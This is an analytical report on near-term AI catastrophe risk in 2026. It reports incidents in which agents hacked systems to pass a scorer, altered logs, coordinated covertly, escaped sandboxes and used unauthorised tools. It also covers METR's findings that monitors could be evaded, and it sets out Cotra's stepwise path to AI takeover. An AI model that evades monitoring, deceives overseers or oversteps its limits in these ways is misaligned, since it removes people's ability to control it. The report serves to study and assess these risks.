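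Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured and the attacks on simulated networks suggest that current agents come closest to this standard in engineering and hacking. However, neither kind of test compares the agents with the best people, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite hacking challenges.

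Agents are much weaker at strategy. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. The model earned nothing in any of its four runs. Newer models may do better, but for now the condition is only partly met. Carlsmith deliberately set the condition's threshold low enough to include some systems that would not be very threatening by themselves.

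Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or constant, and the system doesn't have to plan all the time. It only has to behave enough like a planner that we can predict what it does by treating it as one. A text model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't choosing its output to promote an objective. The July agents met the definition when they designed experiments to learn about the scorer, assigned the work and built on the results over several days.

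A system has strategic awareness if it can predict reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings, and uses this knowledge in its plans. Such a system could judge about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Current models probably have much of this knowledge, since chatbots can discuss such questions at length, but the evidence that they use it in their plans is mixed. The July agents collected credentials and infrastructure for later use, but they gave little thought to how people would react.

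### The remaining steps of the argument

Carlsmith's first premise is that systems with all three properties will become possible and affordable by 2070. The others are that:

- people will have strong incentives to build them;
- building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy;
- some deployed systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage;
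- the problem will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone; and
- this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Most of the doubt in Carlsmith's estimates is about what happens after capable systems exist. In 2021, Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. Treating the first premise as certain and changing nothing else would raise the total only to about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022, which would become more than 15% by the same calculation.

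The premise about incentives has held up well. Carlsmith thought companies might automate most work with specialised systems that don't plan, but companies have invested heavily in agents because planning is so useful.

The evidence on whether safe systems are much harder to build is mixed. OpenAI did not recognise how dangerous its research model's persistence was until after the July attack. But Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox in the simulated tasks where Mythos 5 often had, so developers can evidently reduce a particular behaviour quickly. Carlsmith's standard, however, requires that a system never seek power on any input it meets in use, and no set of tests can establish that.

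The known incidents have caused far less than $1 trillion of damage, and nobody has observed anything like general disempowerment. Carlsmith's last premise is partly a question of values. He assumes only that AI systems outside our control should not take power from us, not that humans should always keep it.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a much earlier stage of an escape. It assessed whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Moody, a technology writer, objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that the word "rogue" treats software too much like a person. METR's definition avoids that problem because it depends on whether people know about the agents and have permitted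 them, not on the agents' motives.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

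METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to assess what agents can do. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR found that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

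METR found possible motives in ordinary work, because extra resources help an agent finish a hard task. 80,000 Hours recounts a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account that had run out of credit. The model reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, so it used a free AI model it found online. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

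In a test of opportunity, David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude and got past the monitoring with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could also have read Rein's notes. Models were at a disadvantage compared with Rein, because even the most advanced ones still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misaligned Claude within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant.

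METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours states the conclusion about small deployments without the word "plausibly". METR did not report that any agent had started a rogue deployment.

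The companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. They could redact non-public details, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided comparing the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check all the evidence behind them.

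### What robustness would take

A robust rogue deployment would have to keep its access to computing power after people tried to take it away. Its agents would need to predict what investigators would look at, keep many separate records consistent, and coordinate without being detected. If people shut down one part, the rest would have to keep running.

Keeping a deployment of agents hidden is harder than breaking into a computer, because a single mistake can expose all of it. Suppose the agents must make 100 decisions to stay hidden, and they get each one right 99% of the time. The probability that they stay hidden is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per decision, it is about 90%. Real decisions aren't independent, but the example shows how a modest improvement in judgement could make a deployment much more likely to stay hidden.

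In early 2026, the agents' judgement was poor. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models could barely tell them apart. The models might have been even worse at inventing such strategies.

The July intrusion is broadly consistent with METR's verdict. Agents communicated secretly for weeks, but OpenAI had not followed up on the warning signs, and it stopped the agents soon after the 19 July alert, so they never had to withstand a long, determined investigation. Nobody had permitted what the agents did, but people had started all the runs, so the case was not clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

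METR expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It had not published a second round by early December, but it had reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review that relied entirely on the company's internal report. These reviews cover only one of the four companies, so they don't replace a second round.

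Reassuring claims about AI capabilities can quickly go out of date. In a 2025 risk report that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. GPT-6.2 Astra has since worked alone for more than five hours to take over a simulated network.

### Cotra's path through an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, who led the Frontier Risk Report with Hjalmar Wijk and helped investigate the July intrusion, thinks a takeover may be much closer than these assessments suggest. Writing in a personal capacity in August 2026, Cotra compared the intrusion with the cheating known six months earlier and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is an informal judgement, not a probability of takeover. It describes how far agents' behaviour had moved from cheating on a single test toward taking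 over an AI company, a distance nobody has a scale for measuring.

Cotra bases the judgement on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how willing they were to deceive. In her Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, she says a typical cheat a year earlier lasted minutes, and the most ambitious cases in the Frontier Risk Report lasted hours. The July agents pursued research projects for days. They also sought resources for general use, such as better internet access.

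The path to a takeover that Cotra describes begins with agents setting up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. Agents have gained administrator access at OpenAI, but nobody has reported that they used it to launch agents of their own. Cotra believes the July agents would probably have done so if they had found an easy way. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to establish a covert, persistent deployment within six months, or by about February 2027. This forecast covers only the first step toward a takeover.

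Next, the deployment would weaken the systems meant to find and remove it. Some July agents altered records of their own actions, but in small tests aimed at the scorer. Agents also made their foothold in Hugging Face hard to remove. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cites the company's finding that it had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. But the agents directing the attack ran at OpenAI, and activity fell sharply when many of those runs stopped. Nobody has seen agents hold out for long against people who knew about them.

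The deployment would then recruit newer models, either by contacting them or by tampering with their training data. The closest observed case occurred on 19 July, when agents running on a different model reused earlier agents' material. Deliberate tampering to make a later model loyal to the agents is still conjecture.

As the company handed more of its work to compromised agents, the agents could gain control of its operations and of future AI systems. Companies are already handing research work to AI agents, but it is conjecture that agents could gain lasting control this way. In the final step, which is also conjecture, governments and armed forces depend on the compromised systems, and the agents use that dependence to seize power.

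Much depends on whether agents would try as hard to deceive people as the July agents tried to deceive a scorer. Cotra thinks they easily might. The same models understand people well enough to give relationship advice, and the July agents planned around the scorer because they had read about it in the ExploitGym paper. If the paper had said that people read the transcripts, as METR's staff do, the agents might have tried to fool people instead.

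Some evidence supports this. One July agent worded a proposed change to Hugging Face's code so that it would look harmless to a reviewer. Moody describes another incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They made some edits from an account with nearly the same name as an administrator's, though nobody knows why. But these deceptions were short, and the path requires agents to mislead a whole company for months. The poor results on Rein's strategies are evidence that models could not do that in early 2026.

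The path also depends on enough of the later models joining in. Patel had expected any conspiracy to collapse as soon as one agent reported it, but changed his mind after learning that none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board had done so. However, nearly all of those agents ran on the same model, and other models can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to copy cheats in Vaid's experiments. A deployment that depended on recruiting each new model could fail if one of them similarly refused to take part.

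Cotra thinks people might not notice such a failure or other clues. Agents make so many innocent mistakes that sabotage could look like another one, and people increasingly rely on other agents to read the records, as the July investigators did. This is a good reason not to assume that no rogue deployments exist just because none have been detected, but it doesn't make the later steps likely.

### The dispute over instrumental convergence

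Carlsmith and Cotra both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same things, such as access, money and computing power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea are too weak to support the case for catastrophe.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would therefore pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get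 away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

One defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that training will give agents the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens, but points out that a wrong goal could be as minor as slightly overvaluing green tea. A catastrophe requires an agent that places far too little weight on human disempowerment, and he finds no example close to that. He also doubts that advanced systems would follow instructions blindly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

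Another defence is mathematical. Turner and colleagues (2021) defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (value of the best plan from this state − reward for the state itself)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that agents tend to do best by keeping their options open. Suppose an agent can shut down or move to any of four other states, and will stay in whichever it chooses. If we assign five different values to these outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest value in one-fifth of the cases, so an agent that values later rewards would avoid shutdown in the other four-fifths.

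Thorstad replies with a thought experiment. Suppose we add Dreamland, a set of 95 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. By the same method of counting, the agent would enter Dreamland in 95% of cases. If that is right, adding such states is an easy way to make agents safe. But if we think a capable agent would treat all 95 states as much the same, we also can't learn much about whether it would resist shutdown by counting outcomes.

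Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already raised related objections. In Thorstad's view, the theorems ignore designers' choices and model agents that lack moral understanding or motivation. They also treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity yet simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning.

These objections succeed against the theorems, because counting possible goals does not show which goals training will produce. But the 2026 evidence comes from real agents, so it can support instrumental convergence even if the proofs don't.

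That evidence largely answers doubts about Goal Pursuit, at least for some models. Many of the July agents joined the attack partly to obtain infrastructure or credentials. Breaking into a company to get a passing score also looks rather like Thorstad's bank robbery. The tendency doesn't seem limited to hacking tests, since Cotra notes that an OpenAI agent also broke out of its containment on a biology task that lacked a necessary tool. Still, some models never took a forbidden shortcut in the instrumental choices experiments.

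The year's incidents also weaken Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. Claude Mythos 5 recognised what was wrong with publishing its malicious package, then reasoned its way around the objection. A model's answer to a direct moral question is therefore weak evidence of what it will do many steps into a difficult task. The July agents also combined great skill with poor judgement, although the poor judgement limited what they achieved.

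Catastrophic Goal Pursuit remains unsupported, because no incident shows an agent accepting enormous harm to humanity to reach its goal. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and they sometimes accepted limits. Cotra would answer that the early steps don't require an agent to accept such harm. A group of agents whose only goal was to keep cheating could seek a little more access each time, and nothing guarantees that it would stop before people lost control. Thorstad's argument is a reason to expect most agents to stop, because their other values would matter more as the harm grew. None of the known incidents went far enough to test that expectation.

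### Requirements and observations

The table compares what each route to a catastrophe requires with what people had observed by early December 2026.

| Requirement | Routes that need it | Observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ability at tasks that bring power | Escape and malicious use | Strong coding and hacking | Reliable strategy against active opponents |
| Planning around obstacles | Escape; helps in the others | Projects lasting several days, with new routes after old ones closed | Coherent secret plans lasting months |
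| Willingness to break limits | Escape and some accidents | Break-ins, false identities and altered records | Acceptance of catastrophic harm to reach a goal |
| Unauthorised agents | Escape | METR judged small rogue deployments plausible in early 2026 | A confirmed deployment that agents launched themselves |
| Survival against a determined shutdown | Escape | A foothold at Hugging Face that was hard to remove | Agents that kept running after such an effort |
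| Influence over later models | Escape through an AI company | Later agents reusing earlier agents' material | Agents deliberately corrupting a new model's training |
| Control of a company, then of hard power | Escape through an AI company | Companies handing research work to agents | Agents gaining lasting control of any institution |
| An operator who wants catastrophic harm, and an agent that complies | Malicious use | An espionage campaign in which an agent did most of the work | Damage near $1 trillion |
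| A critical system that an agent can damage faster than people can respond | Accident | Test agents reaching real outside systems by mistake | A catastrophic failure of such a system |

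## Turning the evidence into an estimate of near-term risk

A list of what agents have and haven't done does not give a probability of harm. To get one, an assessor can break the risk into steps and estimate each of them:

expected harm = number of runs × chance that a run leaves its bounds × chance that nobody notices in time × chance that it persists × harm if it does

A run leaves its bounds when the agent does something its operator forbade or clearly did not want. A run persists when the agent, or something it set up, keeps working after the run should have ended. Each probability applies only to runs in which the earlier steps happened. The values in this table are illustrative, not measured.

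| Step | Illustrative value | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a year | 100 million | 100,000,000 |
| The run leaves its bounds | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Nobody notices in time | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| It persists | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Incident counts are only a rough guide to the first of these chances, because the published rates range from about 1 in 12 to 1 in 69 million depending on which runs the investigators included. An assessor probably can't know any of the three chances even to within a factor of 10. If each is off by a factor of 10 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 54 (10 to the power √3) in either direction. If all three errors go the same way, the estimate is off by a factor of 1,000.

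Errors often do go in the same direction, because someone who underestimates a model will tend to underestimate all three chances. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had tools that could have detected what the July agents intended. He said it had not applied them to those tests because it underestimated the system.

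An average figure for harm can also mislead. Suppose a persistent run usually costs $1 million, but one in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is about $11 million, of which $10 million comes from an outcome nobody has observed. It is clearer to report the expected number of ordinary incidents separately from the probability of a catastrophe, here 1 in 100,000 a year. Incident records can improve the first figure a good deal but the second only slightly.

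### What clean tests can show

A developer may run thousands of tests in which nothing goes wrong, but that does not make the true rate zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a completely clean set of n tests would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, so rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if a developer sees no events in 10,000 test runs, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million runs, that would be 30,000 events, though the real number might be zero. To lower the limit to three events, the developer would need 100 million test runs with no events, as many as the runs it wanted to predict.

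The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the developer would notice every event. If the developer's checks catch only half of the events, the limit doubles to 60,000.

Real use supplies far more runs than testing can. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but weak evidence against rare or hidden harm. When METR wrote this, nobody had discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The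 break-in happened in private testing, so it could not appear in the record of public use. Each new model also starts without such a record.

### When agents share what they find

Multiplying the chance for one run by the number of runs gives a sound estimate only if the runs don't affect one another. If 100 agents work separately and each has a 1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, one gets out on average. If they share a message board, the first to succeed can tell the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and if its method works for everyone, all 100 then get out, which raises the average to 63.

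The chance of persistence changes even more. If each of 100 runs independently has a 10% chance of still working the next day, the chance that at least one is still working is 99.997%. One remaining run with the group's notes may be enough to continue the work.

Acting together can also make agents easier to catch, because hundreds leave more traces than one, and an alarm about one can expose the rest. But safeguards can fail together too. Three checks that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1 in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but could miss 1 in 10 if all three rely on the same mistaken assumption.

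An assessor should therefore estimate these chances for a whole group of agents that could reach one another. This group may be larger than its operator intended, as it was in July.

### How safeguards change the figures

OpenAI found that its customers' system prompt and harness could cut overstepping 100-fold. In the illustrative chain, a cut of that size would reduce the number of runs outside their bounds from 1,000 to 10, and persistent runs from one a year to one a century.

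Much of that benefit disappears if some runs lack the safeguards. With 90% of runs covered, the overall rate falls to 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100, or 0.109 of its original level, about a ninefold cut. With 99% covered, the cut is about 50-fold. These figures assume the uncovered runs are no more dangerous than the others. In July they were much more dangerous, because OpenAI had left the usual safeguards off tests that asked models to hack.

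Monitoring lowers the chance that agents' actions go unnoticed. Before the intrusion, OpenAI monitored the chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It found that its monitoring as of late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was probably an easier test than a new incident would be, since OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this one. Testers from METR and Redwood Research later found gaps in the coverage.

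An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs as early as May. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm that a severe alert is a false alarm within 30 minutes of receiving it. The July agents took hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to others, so a pause that quick could have prevented most of the intrusion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers.

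Isolation makes a run less likely to leave its bounds, but complete isolation is hard to achieve. After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections that agents might use to reach the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had its own agents look for weaknesses, and they found flaws in almost all of the remaining services that gave them limited access to the internet, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI has since patched flaws and tightened the restrictions, but the exercise suggests that a risk estimate will be too low if it assumes a sandbox works as intended.

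### What the published estimates are about

Published judgements of AI risk can seem to contradict one another because they concern different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes the rest of the statement, in which Hubinger called the risk from present models low. Hubinger worries about AI systems building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, until they produce superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

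Spreading 10% evenly over ten years would give about 1% a year, but Hubinger's reasoning implies a lower risk now and a higher one later. An estimate like this also has different steps from the chain for today's agents. For example, using illustrative numbers rather than Hubinger's, a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it and a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result would give 12%. Today's incidents affect such an estimate mainly through the chance of losing control, because they are evidence of how well companies can control what they build.

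Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, has made a prediction about that middle step alone. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several overall estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. None of these figures is a measurement, and Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The similarity of the numbers adds little confidence, because these people have seen much of the same evidence and know one another's arguments.

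Anthropic's official rating covers models it has already built. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour. If it had missed it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on Anthropic being right about its models' motives. The company acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that their abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic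 veto publication, but they state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot", meaning that today's models can already cause loss-of-control incidents if they lack proper safeguards. It gave no probability. OpenAI's claim is compatible with Anthropic's rating because the rating takes Anthropic's safeguards into account.

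The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made more specific predictions. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

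The main reason for the change was the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's study of Anthropic. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that their model was wrong but could not establish why. But the 1.7 estimate is rough, and such a sharp conflict with the model may mean that the estimate is wrong too. METR's own range for Anthropic's overall rate went down to 1.3. The methods Lifland and colleagues tried gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods extend the same recent trends.

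These are forecasts of ability, not harm. Lifland and colleagues connect the two by arguing that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

### How fast ability becomes harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they classed AI with electricity and the internet.

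Part of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is a factual one about how soon agents will be good at deciding what is worth studying. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between agents' performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on tasks without them. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress applies to well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right. Agents may be speeding up coding and experiments while people still decide what is worth studying.

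The other part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that a superhuman AI researcher would exist by next December. Lifland and colleagues would expect it to improve itself rapidly and fear that people could not control the result. Kapoor and colleagues would expect many more obstacles before that ability changed how institutions work.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger for benefits than for harm. A new drug needs approval before doctors can prescribe it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need the company to adopt anything. An AI company also faces fewer obstacles internally, since it can use a new model as soon as it is ready, and Cotra's path to a takeover starts inside such a company. The later steps of that path involve governments and armed forces, which usually change slowly. The limits that Kapoor and colleagues describe are therefore more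 reassuring about a takeover of society within a year than about a severe intrusion.

### What would change an estimate within a year

An assessor can decide in advance how much a new observation should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with better models. Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. The assessor also thinks experts are 80% likely to accept the agents' papers by mid-2027 if that hypothesis is true, and 20% likely if it is false. Acceptance would then multiply the odds by four and raise the estimate to 50%, while another rejection would divide them by four and lower it to about 6%. The numbers are again illustrative, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder to explain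 away an unwelcome result.

A year without a catastrophe would change an estimate of the annual risk very little, because such a year would be almost as likely if the risk were 1% as if it were much lower. It would be 99% likely at a risk of 1% and 99.99% likely at a risk of 0.01%.

Evidence about the separate steps would be more useful. The chance of persistence is largely guesswork so far, so the estimate should rise if agents launched copies of themselves without permission or kept running after a determined attempt to stop them. It should also rise if overstepping proved common in ordinary work with all the usual safeguards on. A speed-up like Anthropic's at another company would make the AI Futures Project's forecasts more credible, while a new estimate of Anthropic's speed-up near 1.3 would remove much of the support for them.

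A developer could support a lower estimate of the chance that nobody notices misbehaviour by planting known bad runs among ordinary ones and counting how many its monitors miss. If the monitors caught all of 100 planted runs, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about 3%, compared with 10% in the illustrative chain. That limit would apply only to misbehaviour like the planted examples. The risk estimate would also fall if newer models overstepped less often, provided they hadn't merely become better at recognising tests.

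### Decisions the evidence already supports

People can agree on an action without agreeing on a probability. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a $1 billion safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points. Isolating and monitoring internal tests makes sense on all the views above, because it would have prevented damage that has already happened.

The case for slowing AI development depends more on the forecasts. If a system that nobody can control may be only a year or two away, waiting for a worse incident could leave too little time to act. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's statement, suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary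 ban on improving models' capabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. OpenAI's own forecast supports their view. The company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the July agents' abilities soon, and one company's safeguards don't restrain another company's models.

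After the intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned. 杨 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should not take the slowdown as a sign of imminent catastrophe.

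In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after discovering that agents in a supposedly isolated environment had reached an outside chatbot. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced a restart on 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes how the company used its strongest models to test the new defences. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI plans to keep these models offline during training until it considers its safeguards sufficient. It is unclear whether the restart included the large run OpenAI put on hold in August.

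A hold at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model it called Model 2, but Axios reported that the company was not broadly slowing development.
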